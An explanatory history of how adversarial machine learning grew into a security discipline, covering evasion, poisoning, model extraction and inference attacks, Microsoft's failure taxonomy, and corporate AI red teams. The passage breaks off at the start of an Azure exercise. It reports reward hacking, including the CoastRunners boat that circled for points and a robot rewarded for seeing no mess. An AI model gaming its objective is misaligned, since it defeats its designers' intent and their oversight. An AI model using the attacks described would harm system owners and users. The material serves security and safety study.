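# How adversarial machine learning became a cybersecurity discipline, 2018 to 2022, and why misaligned objectives were left out

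## Attacks on learning systems and the alignment problem before 2018

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A spam filter, for example, learns from thousands of sorted emails which words tend to mark junk. Learning from data gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not. A spammer can reword a message until the filter passes it, or feed the filter misleading examples while it is still learning. Researchers, many of them in computer security, had studied such attacks since at least 2004. Between 2018 and 2022, large companies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Defense Department's research agency DARPA took up the subject, and it gained the features of a cybersecurity discipline, including standing teams of testers and a public catalogue of attack techniques.

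A second literature, on alignment, was growing alongside the work on attacks. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the objectives its designers intend. The typical failure can happen without an attacker, when a system achieves the goal its designers wrote down but the result is not what they meant. The new security institutions mostly did not address such failures. Whether they created this division or inherited it depends partly on how separate the two literatures already were before 2018.

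### Attacks, access and the properties at stake

Information security traditionally protects three properties on behalf of a system's owner: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and outputs stay correct) and availability (legitimate users can keep using the system). *Wild Patterns* (2017), a retrospective by Biggio and Roli of the University of Cagliari, sorts attacks on learning systems by the property each violates. The table follows this classification and adds membership inference.

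| Attack | What the attacker does | Example | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives a wrong output | A spammer misspells the words that a filter has learned to distrust | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Tampers with training data or the training process so that the resulting model misbehaves | A saboteur trains a road-sign reader to take any stop sign with a certain mark for a speed limit | Integrity, or availability if the model becomes useless |
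| Model extraction | Copies a model, or its parameters, by querying it and recording the answers | A rival sends a paid prediction service thousands of queries and trains a copy on the replies | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | An outsider finds a hospital's model oddly confident about one patient and concludes that it learned from that patient's file | Confidentiality |

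How much these attacks matter depends on the attacker, so security practitioners start with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and Roli represent the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w): the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm with its training objective, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and must collect similar data and train a substitute model to practise on. A black-box attacker can only send queries and observe the outputs. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing else about the model, since someone attacking an animal classifier already knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

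Researchers assume white-box access even though it is rare in practice. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) assumes that the attacker can see the victim's training data. The researchers called this assumption generally unrealistic but kept it because it gives a worst case.

Once the threat model is fixed, an attack can be written as an optimisation problem. Let D be the samples the attacker controls and Φ(D) the set of altered versions the attacker can produce. The best attack is the D′ in Φ(D) that maximises A(D′, θ), where A measures how well the altered samples serve the attacker's goal. For evasion, A is the margin by which the model scores a wrong answer above the right one, and Φ limits how far the input may move. Poisoning fits the same formula, and in both cases A encodes the goal of a person outside the system.

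In military exercises, the red team plays the enemy. Computer security borrowed the term for people who break into an organisation's network with its permission. An AI red team attacks its own organisation's AI systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Under the heading of proactive security, Biggio and Roli likewise recommend that designers simulate likely attacks before deployment instead of waiting for real ones.

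### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli date adversarial machine learning to 2004, though many papers date it to 2014, when attacks on image-recognising neural networks became famous. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter (one that adds up a weight for each word) and leave the message readable. Biggio and Roli have a stake in the earlier date, since part of their argument is that their own work came first, but the earlier papers support it.

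The first general framework came from a security group at Berkeley. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used the example of an intrusion detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags the rest. They classified attacks along three axes. Causative attacks alter the training data, while exploratory attacks only probe the trained detector. Targeted attacks concern one particular intrusion, while indiscriminate attacks concern any intrusion. Integrity attacks get an intrusion past the detector, while availability attacks cause so many errors that administrators have to switch it off. Every category assumes an adversary. They also proposed defences, which they called speculative.

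The subject had a name by 2011, when Huang, Joseph and colleagues published *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The paper described an "emerging field" and added privacy to the list of violations. It also recast the problem as a game in which the defender picks a learning algorithm and the attacker picks a way of corrupting the training data, the test data or both. The outcome is how often the trained model makes errors.

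Their main case was SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. The attacker sends emails containing a whole dictionary. When the user marks them as spam and the filter retrains, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and sends real mail to the junk folder. The researchers tested this on a filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and found that contaminating a small percentage of the training set seriously damaged the filter. Spammers have a motive for this attack because a user who keeps losing mail will probably turn the filter off, which lets their advertisements through.

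In a second, slower kind of attack, someone who plans to flood a network first adds junk traffic to the data that the network's anomaly detector learns from, a little more each week, until a real flood no longer stands out. When the junk grew by 5 or 15 per cent a week, the detector's miss rate rose markedly within a few weeks. Growth of 1 or 2 per cent a week took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

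The field had a taxonomy, worked attacks and a workshop series (AISec, which reached its tenth edition in 2017) well before most people had heard of it. In 2013 and 2014, the target shifted to neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r. They found such a change for every network and every sample they studied, and it was usually too slight to see. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Their best-known figure shows ordinary photographs that the network classified as ostriches once they had been altered.

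In their tests on images of handwritten digits, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly legible, still left 51% of them correctly classified. The flaws were therefore hard to find by random testing but easy to find by search. Examples built to fool one two-layer network also fooled a second, smaller one 20.3% of the time, though examples built on the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, already larger than the computed changes, never fooled the smaller network, and noise of 0.3 did so only 5% of the time. Such transfer makes black-box attacks practical, because the attacker can build examples on a substitute model.

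*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers share this weakness with deep networks. It argued that the results suggest such models are not learning the concepts behind the labels, even when they do well on the test set.

Biggio and Roli recount that Biggio's group and Szegedy's group found the same gradient-based attacks independently. Biggio's group was looking for them because it wanted to know how a criminal would get malware past a detector. Szegedy's group wanted to understand what neural networks learn. It expected that changing a network's label for an image would require a visible change to the object or its background, and was surprised that it did not. One of the founding results of modern adversarial machine learning therefore came from work on interpretation that did not consider attackers.

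The two starting points led to different tests. A researcher studying a network's sensitivity looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer. Biggio and Roli argue that a security tester should instead assume the attacker will change the input as much as allowed to push the model as far into error as possible. Tests with weak attacks had already misled people. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against a nonlinear classifier, and they credited the nonlinearity. But they had in effect designed the attack for linear models. The gradient method soon defeated nonlinear models, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it against PDF detectors.

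### Objectives that fail without an attacker

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did for alignment roughly what the Berkeley group had done for security. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to shift discussion from superintelligence to problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. They focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other implementation errors.

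Of their five problems, reward hacking matters most for what follows. It occurs when a system scores highly on its stated objective in a way that defeats the intended one. They discuss it in reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program that acts in some environment) receives a numerical reward and learns whatever behaviour raises it. Their running example is a cleaning robot. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may shut its eyes, and if it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it may make more. They trace such failures to general causes, not just careless design. The agent often perceives only part of what the designers care about. Complicated programs have bugs, and the agent can exploit a bug in the reward calculation to score higher. A measure that tracks the real goal under ordinary conditions can also stop tracking it once a system optimises the measure hard, an effect economists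 call Goodhart's law.

Within months, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described a real case. Their team had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The team had assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and learned to circle there, timing each turn to hit them as they came back. Along the way it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course. Without finishing the race, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

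Nobody had attacked the system. The inputs were genuine, the game counted the points correctly and no data leaked. As in the attack formula, something was maximising an objective, but here the designers had set the objective and the search ran inside the system. The boat was one agent in one game, and Clark and Amodei called the result harmless and amusing. The example shows that the mechanism is real but gives little evidence of how often it occurs. Amodei and colleagues had acknowledged that such problems might not arise in the simple systems of the day, or might be easy to fix.

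"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) said that a learning system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", because training drives it towards any flaw in how the designers wrote the reward. The paper suggested borrowing defences from security, including sandboxes to keep the agent away from its own reward signal, deliberate trip wires, and training on adversarial examples when the reward is itself a learned model. It also described adversarial examples as one manifestation of reward hacking. But at the end it listed security, meaning what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system, as a neighbouring field, next to privacy, fairness and the misuse of AI to harm people. It called these topics closely related to accidents, or overlapping with them, and left them to others. At least one influential alignment paper had therefore separated accidents from attacks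 two years before any of the security institutions existed.

### The security mindset

Other alignment writers thought the two problems were more closely connected. They called what the problems shared "security mindset", a phrase from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. An entry titled *security mindset* on the forum LessWrong reproduces his example of a liquid with a unique identifier, which owners can paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

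Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the idea to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. Coral imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, and supposes that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, nobody would hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent adversary who understands the program may find one. When Amber concludes that the trouble is a clever opponent, Coral corrects her: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Any force that systematically selects for unusual outcomes will drive a system into states its designers never considered.

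On this view, ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time, while the security mindset means questioning the assumptions on which the whole defence rests. In Coral's example, an ordinary paranoid encrypts a file of passwords and hides the key. A better designer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that no key can reverse, so a thief who reads the file still cannot log in. Yudkowsky's counterpart in AI is a system that might improve itself overnight. Its designers should make it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve more, rather than rely on an estimate of how fast it could improve. A sequel published the next day, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), begins with Amber asking how much this matters for a new kind of system under "potentially adverse optimization pressures".

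In a research agenda on aligning machine-learning systems, Taylor et al. (2016) held that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. Security researchers already worked by a similar rule. Barreno and colleagues followed standard practice in assuming that the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

Szegedy's digits support the narrower half of the analogy between training and attack. A search with no malice behind it found a way to make the network misclassify every image, though heavy random noise often failed to do so, and training led the boat to its lagoon in much the same way. The other half is harder to accept, because a human attacker studies the defence and adapts to it, whereas a training procedure only follows the reward. Designers who repair the reward have no opponent left to beat.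 On this view, reward hacking is an engineering fault, at least until systems can plan around their overseers. *AI safety mindset*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki that covers alignment, describes a further difference. Computer security takes its adversaries as given, while the designers of a very capable AI are trying to avoid building one.

Alignment writers took methods and metaphors from security, and security researchers took little in return. The framework in Biggio and Roli covers attacks on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it does not apply to an agent that pursues a reward.

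### The institutions of 2018 to 2022

The organisations and documents in the table below came out of the security side of this history. Microsoft published two lists of machine-learning failures in 2019, one for attacks and one for accidents. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, compiled the catalogues of 2020 and 2021. It modelled both on ATT&CK, its existing catalogue of what intruders do in computer networks.

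| Year | Institution or document | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Microsoft AI Red Team | A standing group that attacks Microsoft's own AI systems |
| 2019 | GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) | A four-year DARPA research programme on defences |
| 2019 | NIST's draft taxonomy | A proposed US government vocabulary for attacks, defences and their consequences |
| 2020 | Adversarial ML Threat Matrix | A catalogue of attacks on machine learning by MITRE, Microsoft and partners |
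| 2021 | MITRE ATLAS | The successor to the Threat Matrix |

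## Microsoft's division of failures into attacks and accidents

Microsoft's two lists of machine-learning failures appeared in November 2019 in one short paper, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) noted that more than 200 papers on adversarial failures had come out in two years, and that engineers, lawyers and policymakers could not keep up. Two of the five authors worked at Microsoft. The other three came from Harvard Law School and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, which may be why the paper gives so much attention to whether an attacker has broken any rule.

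Earlier taxonomies had covered either attacks or accidents, and Microsoft's was meant to tabulate both. For attacks, it cited two academic surveys. For accidents, it drew directly on the alignment literature, citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a 2018 post by safety researchers at DeepMind.

In Microsoft's taxonomy, a failure is intentional when it is caused by "an active adversary attempting to subvert the system to attain her goals". The adversary may want a wrong classification, private data or a copy of the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

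"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" defines attacks by their cause and accidents by their result, so the two definitions do not quite match up. OpenAI's boat fits the definition of an accident well, because the game counted its points correctly while the boat burned. A classifier that misreads a photograph taken in fog does not fit, because its answer is wrong, yet the paper lists that failure as an accident. In practice, the paper sorts failures by whether an attacker was present.

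The taxonomy was drafted in 2018, then revised after teams across Microsoft, 23 external partners, standards organisations and governments were consulted on how they would use it. The only finding the paper reports from this consultation is that developers and lawyers kept translating machine-learning failures into familiar software attacks, such as data theft. The consultation was a usability study, and the paper does not claim that it checked the lists for completeness.

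### Eleven attacks and six accidents

The table lists the eleven attacks in the paper's order. The last column gives the severity ratings from the threat-modelling guidance that Microsoft published with the paper.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Breaks access rules? | Severity in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation (evasion) | Alters an input to get a chosen response | No | Critical or Important, depending on the variant |
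| Poisoning | Contaminates the training phase | No | Critical if targeted, Important if indiscriminate |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features or training data through careful queries | No | Important, or Critical for sensitive data |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | No | None: a matter for Microsoft's privacy staff |
| Model stealing (extraction) | Reconstructs the model through careful queries | No | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise Moderate |
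| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a task its owner never intended | No | Important to Critical |
| Physical adversarial example | Fools the model with a real object, such as printed eyewear | No | Critical |
| Malicious provider recovering data | Supplies a model and extracts the customer's training data from it | Yes | Important for personal data, otherwise Moderate |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a shared model that others download | Yes | Critical |
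| Backdoor | Trains a customer's model to misbehave when it meets a secret trigger | Yes | Critical |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary bug in the software beneath the model | Yes | Varies, up to Critical |

The six accidents have no such columns. The examples below come from the paper, except for reward hacking, where the paper only links to a long public list of cases.

| Accident | What goes wrong | Example |
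|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The stated reward differs from the one the designers meant | A public collection of AI systems that gamed their objectives |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | A robot knocks over a vase because its reward covers only moving a box |
| Distributional shift | The system cannot adapt when its environment changes | Two agents learned to avoid lava in a simulation and failed when testers moved the lava slightly |
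| Natural adversarial examples | The model fails on an input that nobody altered | Researchers search ordinary data for the cases a model gets wrong |
| Common corruption | The model cannot cope with tilted, zoomed or noisy images | Fog or a change in brightness sharply lowers image-recognition scores |
| Incomplete testing | Nobody tried the system in realistic conditions | Designers prepare for a doctored stop sign and forget that wind can blow one down |

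Reward hacking and side effects are the first two of the six accidents, and the only ones about a system's objective. In the other four, the model encounters conditions that its training or testing did not cover. These four closely resemble the attacks. A natural adversarial example and a perturbation attack can produce the same mistake in the same model, and the difference is whether a person made the input. Two of the six accidents come from a paper by Gilmer and colleagues on the motives for adversarial-example research.

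"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" also names the security property that each attack compromises, largely as Biggio and Roli had done. Some of these classifications fit loosely. The paper lists perturbation as an attack on integrity, which it defines as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system, but someone who alters an X-ray before submitting it has modified the input, not the system.

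They also record whether the attack is black-box or white-box, and count any attacker who knows the algorithm as white-box. This scale is coarser than Biggio and Roli's, but an engineer can use it to judge whether hiding the model would help. In one black-box example, researchers corrupted 8 per cent of a medical dataset, and the model trained on it changed the recommended dose of a blood-thinning drug by about 75 per cent for half of the patients.

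The corresponding entry for every accident is "safety of the system". The paper does not specify what sort of system is exposed or how anyone would notice the failure, so the accident table gives an engineer little help in deciding which accident to worry about first.

### Attacks that break no access rule

Seven attacks are marked "No" on access because the attacker is technically using the system as an ordinary user would, without special privileges and without bypassing a login. People needed only a Twitter account to poison Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Researchers copied a credit-risk model on the commercial service BigML by sending 1,150 queries within ten minutes.

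Model inversion can expose very personal facts. Researchers trained a model on 332 replies to a published survey about how people like their steak cooked, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. They could infer each person's answer about infidelity from the model.

In the four attacks marked "Yes", the attacker either breaks into software in the usual way or abuses a position of trust. "Failure Modes in Machine Learning" qualifies one of these cases: a provider who extracts a customer's data may not have exceeded its authority, depending on the contract.

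Adam Shostack, who wrote the textbook *Threat Modeling*, disputed one of the paper's seven "No" answers in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), a post on his Shostack + Friends Blog. In the paper's first example, someone adds noise to an X-ray so that a normal scan looks abnormal, and needs no special privileges to do it. Shostack sketched how a hospital would handle such images and concluded that the attacker would need permission to write the altered file back into the clinical store. Tampering with a record is also a traditional kind of misuse. His objection is persuasive for the hospital but weaker for an online service that accepts images from anyone. The answer depends on the attacker's access to the system, which the paper's table does not take into account.

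The "No" answers troubled lawyers because liability under the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on whether someone gained access without permission or caused damage. A year before the taxonomy, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) asked in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* when an innocuous input becomes malicious and when a learning system counts as damaged. They thought prosecutors could argue that someone who alters a cheque so that a bank's system reads a higher sum has damaged a computer. Copyright offered owners little help against model stealing, because it protects code as written and a reconstructed model is unlikely to share that code.

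Two of those researchers returned to the question with the law scholar Jonathon Penney and Bruce Schneier in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020). They imagined a legitimate customer attacking a paid image-recognition service, and considered whether each attack would violate the Act's provisions on exceeding authorised access or intentional damage. US appeals courts were split on access. Four held that breaching a website's terms of service could be enough, while three required the user to get around a technical barrier.

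On this analysis, evasion probably breaks neither provision under either reading. Inversion, membership inference and model stealing might be illegal, but only in the four courts that use the broad reading. Poisoning and reprogramming also bypass no barrier, but they probably count as damage because they impair the system's integrity or availability. So "No" in the access column does not mean that an attack is lawful. The 2018 and 2020 papers lean different ways on evasion, although Siva Kumar and Albert worked on both. Other charges may cover some of the attacks that these provisions miss. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), wire fraud could apply in many cases where an attack causes financial loss.

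The 2020 paper favoured the narrow reading of the access rule. It argued that terms of service are unlikely to stop a determined attacker but that security researchers pay attention to them, so punishing breaches would mostly deter the people who find and report flaws. Companies that could not rely on such terms would also have a stronger incentive to build technical defences.

Incident responders, the staff who investigate and contain attacks, normally work from logs of suspicious events, such as a strange program starting on a server. An attacker who sends only permitted queries may leave no such events in the logs. Some attackers leave no trace of their probing, because they can do it all offline on a substitute model and send the real system only the finished input.

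Three months after the taxonomy, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* that responders still lacked a way to score machine-learning vulnerabilities, playbooks for an attack in progress, forensic methods and a way to patch a compromised model. The Microsoft researchers had based their interviews with 28 organisations on the paper's eleven attacks. They said they had not looked into reward hacking, distributional shift or other safety failures.

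### From the lists to Microsoft's engineers

Siva Kumar and his co-authors wanted the taxonomy to change how engineers worked, and Microsoft already had a way to do that. Its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is a set of security checks that run through the whole process of building a product, so a problem added to the SDL becomes part of an engineer's job. In 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web-server software because of a one-line error. The following January the company stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and the SDL grew out of that work. By Microsoft's count, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45 per cent between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and 122 organisations had adopted some form of the process by 2020.

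The 2019 paper claims that Microsoft used the taxonomy "as a lens" to change this process across its entire organisation. Engineers building machine-learning systems now had a threat model to work through before release, and responders had a standard way to classify reported vulnerabilities. Microsoft published both documents alongside the paper, and its announcement, *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems*, described them as already in use at the company. This is Microsoft's own account, and neither the paper nor the announcement gives figures on how many teams followed the guidance or what they found.

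*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for engineers, opens with security review questions about whether the team could detect tampering with its training data, whether the model returns raw confidence scores that an outsider could record, and who can contribute to the datasets. The researchers called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect it and many companies trained on unchecked public data.

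The rest of the document describes the eleven attacks one by one, and most entries compare the attack with a traditional one, propose countermeasures and give a severity. The document compares backdoored models to a compromised software update, for example, and rates them Critical. It advises training all sensitive models in-house and, if a backdoor is found, trusting neither the model nor any data from its provider. To counter model stealing, it recommends rounding the confidence values returned to users, since most honest customers do not need several decimal places. It classes repurposing a model through crafted queries as abuse, and says staff will probably disable the account before they open a security incident.

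The second document is a bug bar, a list that security staff use to judge how serious a reported flaw is. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote it as a supplement to the bar Microsoft already used for ordinary software. Siva Kumar co-wrote the taxonomy, the guidance and the bug bar, so the people who wrote the practical documents knew the accident list well.

### Whether any accident received a rating

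Neither document gives a severity rating or a response procedure for any accident. In the bug bar, Marshall and colleagues write that the taxonomy covers both malicious and accidental behaviour, but that their supplement "focuses entirely on intentional/malicious behaviors" that would lead to a security incident or a fix. Its nine entries are all attacks. The guidance for engineers has numbered entries for the eleven attacks and none for the six accidents.

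A few of the review questions could still help a team catch an accident, such as how it would know if its outputs were wrong but no errors were being reported, and whether it could explain a sudden drop in the model's confidence. A careful engineer might find a distributional shift this way. Reward hacking would be harder to catch because the score, which most teams watch, goes up.

The format could include problems that another team was responsible for, as membership inference shows. Marshall and colleagues call it "a privacy issue, not a security issue", give it no severity and say that Microsoft's privacy staff would lead any response, but they include it because the two fields overlap. They name no team for an engineer to contact about a reward-hacking agent.

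The way security staff rate flaws offers a reasonable explanation for the omission. In Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, a Critical flaw in a server product may drop to Important if an attacker can exploit it only when a user takes some action. That adjustment reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, which doesn't apply to the boat in the lagoon because no one is attacking it. The paper also defines reward hacking and side effects as failures of reinforcement learning, whereas most of the guidance's examples are classifiers such as spam filters, antivirus tools and face recognition.

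This explains why the existing scale did not automatically extend to accidents, but Microsoft could still have rated an accident such as a side effect by the damage it does. The guidance already takes consequences into account for attacks. It raises model inversion from Important to Critical when the stolen data are sensitive, however hard the attack was to carry out.

Shostack made a similar complaint about bias. He liked the attempt to unify attacks and failures in one framework, but he was surprised to find so little on bias in the lists or the review questions. He noted that three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity. He allowed that Microsoft might handle bias in another part of its release process. The same may be true of the six accidents. The guidance came from a working group of the company's committee on AI and ethics, and the committee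 presumably did other work too.

Rating only attacks also creates a practical problem, because responders often cannot tell at first whether an attack has occurred. Microsoft warns that learning systems are largely unable to distinguish malicious input from harmless but unusual data, and that poisoning can go unnoticed while a model's performance "inexplicably degrades". When a model's accuracy falls, it may have been poisoned or may just have encountered new conditions. The response team has a procedure for poisoning, but must establish that someone meant harm before using it.

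### The accident list outside Microsoft's process

Readers outside the company noticed both halves of the paper. Schneier (2019) recommended it as a good basis for threat modelling, and the writer at Boing Boing (2019) named reward hacking as a favourite among the unintended failures. Two years later, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cited the paper and adopted its distinction between intentional and unintentional failures. It included reward hacking and side effects among its examples, and added a further example, objectives that do not adequately specify the values a system should respect. At least some people who wrote about AI policy therefore learned of the alignment problem from a Microsoft security paper.

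Microsoft intended the documents for different readers. Its *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) recommends the bug bar to incident responders, the threat-modelling guidance to developers, and the taxonomy to engineers and policymakers. Accidents appear only in the taxonomy, which comes with no procedure.

This also matters for lawyers. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues observed that courts had no industry standard for judging whether a company had been negligent, because there was no established practice for protecting against "adversarial examples or reward hacking". After 2019 a court could at least compare a company's conduct with what Microsoft told its engineers to do about adversarial examples, but the guidance offered no such comparison for reward hacking.

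Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents its list of failures as a continuation of the 2019 work, but it sorts them by the kind of harm rather than into attacks and accidents. Security failures are losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures harm users or society, for instance when a system serves some users worse than others.

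The bug bar has changed less. Microsoft issued a new bug bar for AI systems in 2023, and the version online in June 2026 still grades attacks by severity. It also covers harmful content, such as hate speech or instructions for weapons, which Microsoft attributes to "system malfunctions or malicious use". Staff mark reports of such content as in or out of scope and give them no severity rating. The bug bar has no category for a system that pursues the wrong objective.

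## Corporate AI red teams and how far other firms followed

In its guidance, Microsoft asked engineers to think through attacks on paper. A red team tests whether those attacks would work. In their interview study of early 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues related both tasks to risk, which depends on how much damage an attack would do and how likely it is. Threat modelling by developers helps to estimate the damage, and an independent team that tries to break the system by any means it can find helps to estimate the likelihood. Suppliers of software to the US government already had to undergo such tests. For AI, the researchers wrote, Facebook had been the first company to start a red team, and others had not explored the idea.

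All the researchers worked at Microsoft, which said in August 2023 that its AI red team dates to 2018. Siva Kumar also writes, in a commentary for SC Media, that he founded the team in 2018. The group may have begun as a few people whom nobody yet called an AI red team. Both accounts appeared five or more years after the founding, so the sentence from 2020 is better evidence of how the work looked at the time.

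### Where the teams sat and whom they hired

Facebook's red team grew out of an internal contest. In 2018 Cristian Canton invited people from across the company to spend three days looking for the most striking ways to trip up its AI systems, according to WIRED's *Facebook’s ‘Red Team’ Hacks Its Own AI Programs* (2020). One group confused the automated hate-speech filters by mixing languages within a post. Another found a trick that people later used to spread pornography on Instagram in early 2019, because Facebook had not treated the fix as urgent. Canton told the magazine that the results convinced him that looking for such weaknesses should be his day job.

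*From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI* (Forbes, 2023) dates Facebook's AI red team to 2019. The team was part of a research department, Facebook AI Applied Research. One member's Facebook AI page, *Caner Hazirbas*, lists computer vision and adversarial machine learning as his interests. The product manager had worked at start-ups that sold AI products to other businesses. His RSA Conference speaker profile, *Stefan Hermanek*, describes the team's job as measuring and improving the adversarial robustness of Facebook's "integrity systems", the models that find and remove banned posts.

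Canton's research fitted that remit. He co-wrote *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes et al., 2020), which tested attacks on models that classify a picture and its accompanying text together. The paper considered attackers with several levels of partial knowledge, rather than the usual white-box or black-box attackers. This suits a social network, where the typical attacker is a spammer who knows roughly what the filter looks for.

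Google described its AI Red Team publicly in July 2023, a month after it published a security framework for AI. The team was organizationally closer to conventional security than Facebook's. Daniel Fabian, a former penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems), ran it along with Google's security and privacy red teams. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a set of conference slides by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, introduces three people with different backgrounds. Thomas Brunner had researched black-box attacks on learning systems, Sarah Hodkinson came from AI ethics with a focus on misuse, and Mikel Rodriguez, who led a related team at Google DeepMind, had helped lead AI red teams for the US Defense Department. Security Boulevard's *Google Launches Red Team to Secure AI Systems Against Attacks* (2023) quotes Fabian on other groups that contribute to the team's work, including Google's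 threat-intelligence analysts and the staff who test its products for abusive content.

Fabian explained in an interview, Help Net Security's *Google's AI Red Team* (2023), that each exercise starts with a scenario that amounts to a threat model of the simulated attacker. If the scenario gives the attacker a foothold inside Google, the conventional red team helps the AI specialists gain one. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) lists six kinds of attack that the team simulates: prompt attacks, training-data extraction, backdoors, adversarial examples, data poisoning and exfiltration. Most have counterparts among Microsoft's eleven attacks of 2019. The clearest addition is prompt attacks, in which text makes a language model ignore its operator's intentions.

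NVIDIA introduced its team in June 2023 in a post by Will Pearce and Joseph Lucas. The team combined offensive security professionals with data scientists and assessed NVIDIA's own machine-learning systems from an information security perspective. The post presents red teams as a stopgap until standards and mature testing exist. NVIDIA had probably been doing such work for some time, since Polyakov's 2021 slide deck, *Practical AI Red Teaming*, names it as an example of an organisation with an AI red team, along with Facebook, Microsoft, OpenAI, the industrial company Bosch and the US Defense Department. However, Polyakov's company sold this kind of testing, and being listed in the deck does not indicate how many people were involved.

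| Team | Founded or first described | Where it sat | Staff | Early remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2018, by its own later account | Alongside the company's responsible-AI staff | "Interdisciplinary experts" | Attacks on Microsoft's AI systems |
| Facebook (now Meta) | 2019 | Facebook AI Applied Research | Machine-learning researchers, with a product manager from start-ups | Robustness of the models that police posts |
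| Google | Described in July 2023 | With Google's security and privacy red teams | Penetration testers and attack researchers | Simulated attacks on Google's AI products |
| NVIDIA | Described in June 2023 | Across security and data science | Offensive security professionals and data scientists | Information security of NVIDIA's own machine-learning systems |

Companies had commercial reasons to publicise these teams. Sven Cattell, founder of the AI Village, a community of AI hackers, told Forbes that trust and safety would become the advantage that protected firms from competitors, and that advertisements would soon claim "Ours is the safest". The public descriptions are good evidence of what the teams were for, but much weaker evidence of how often the teams found serious problems or whether anyone fixed them.

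### An exercise against an internal Azure service

Microsoft did publish some details of one exercise, in which its red team set out to disrupt an internal service of Azure, the company's cloud-computing business. Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft described the service in Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*. Employees used a web portal to request computing resources, and a machine-learning model assigned each job to a physical machine.

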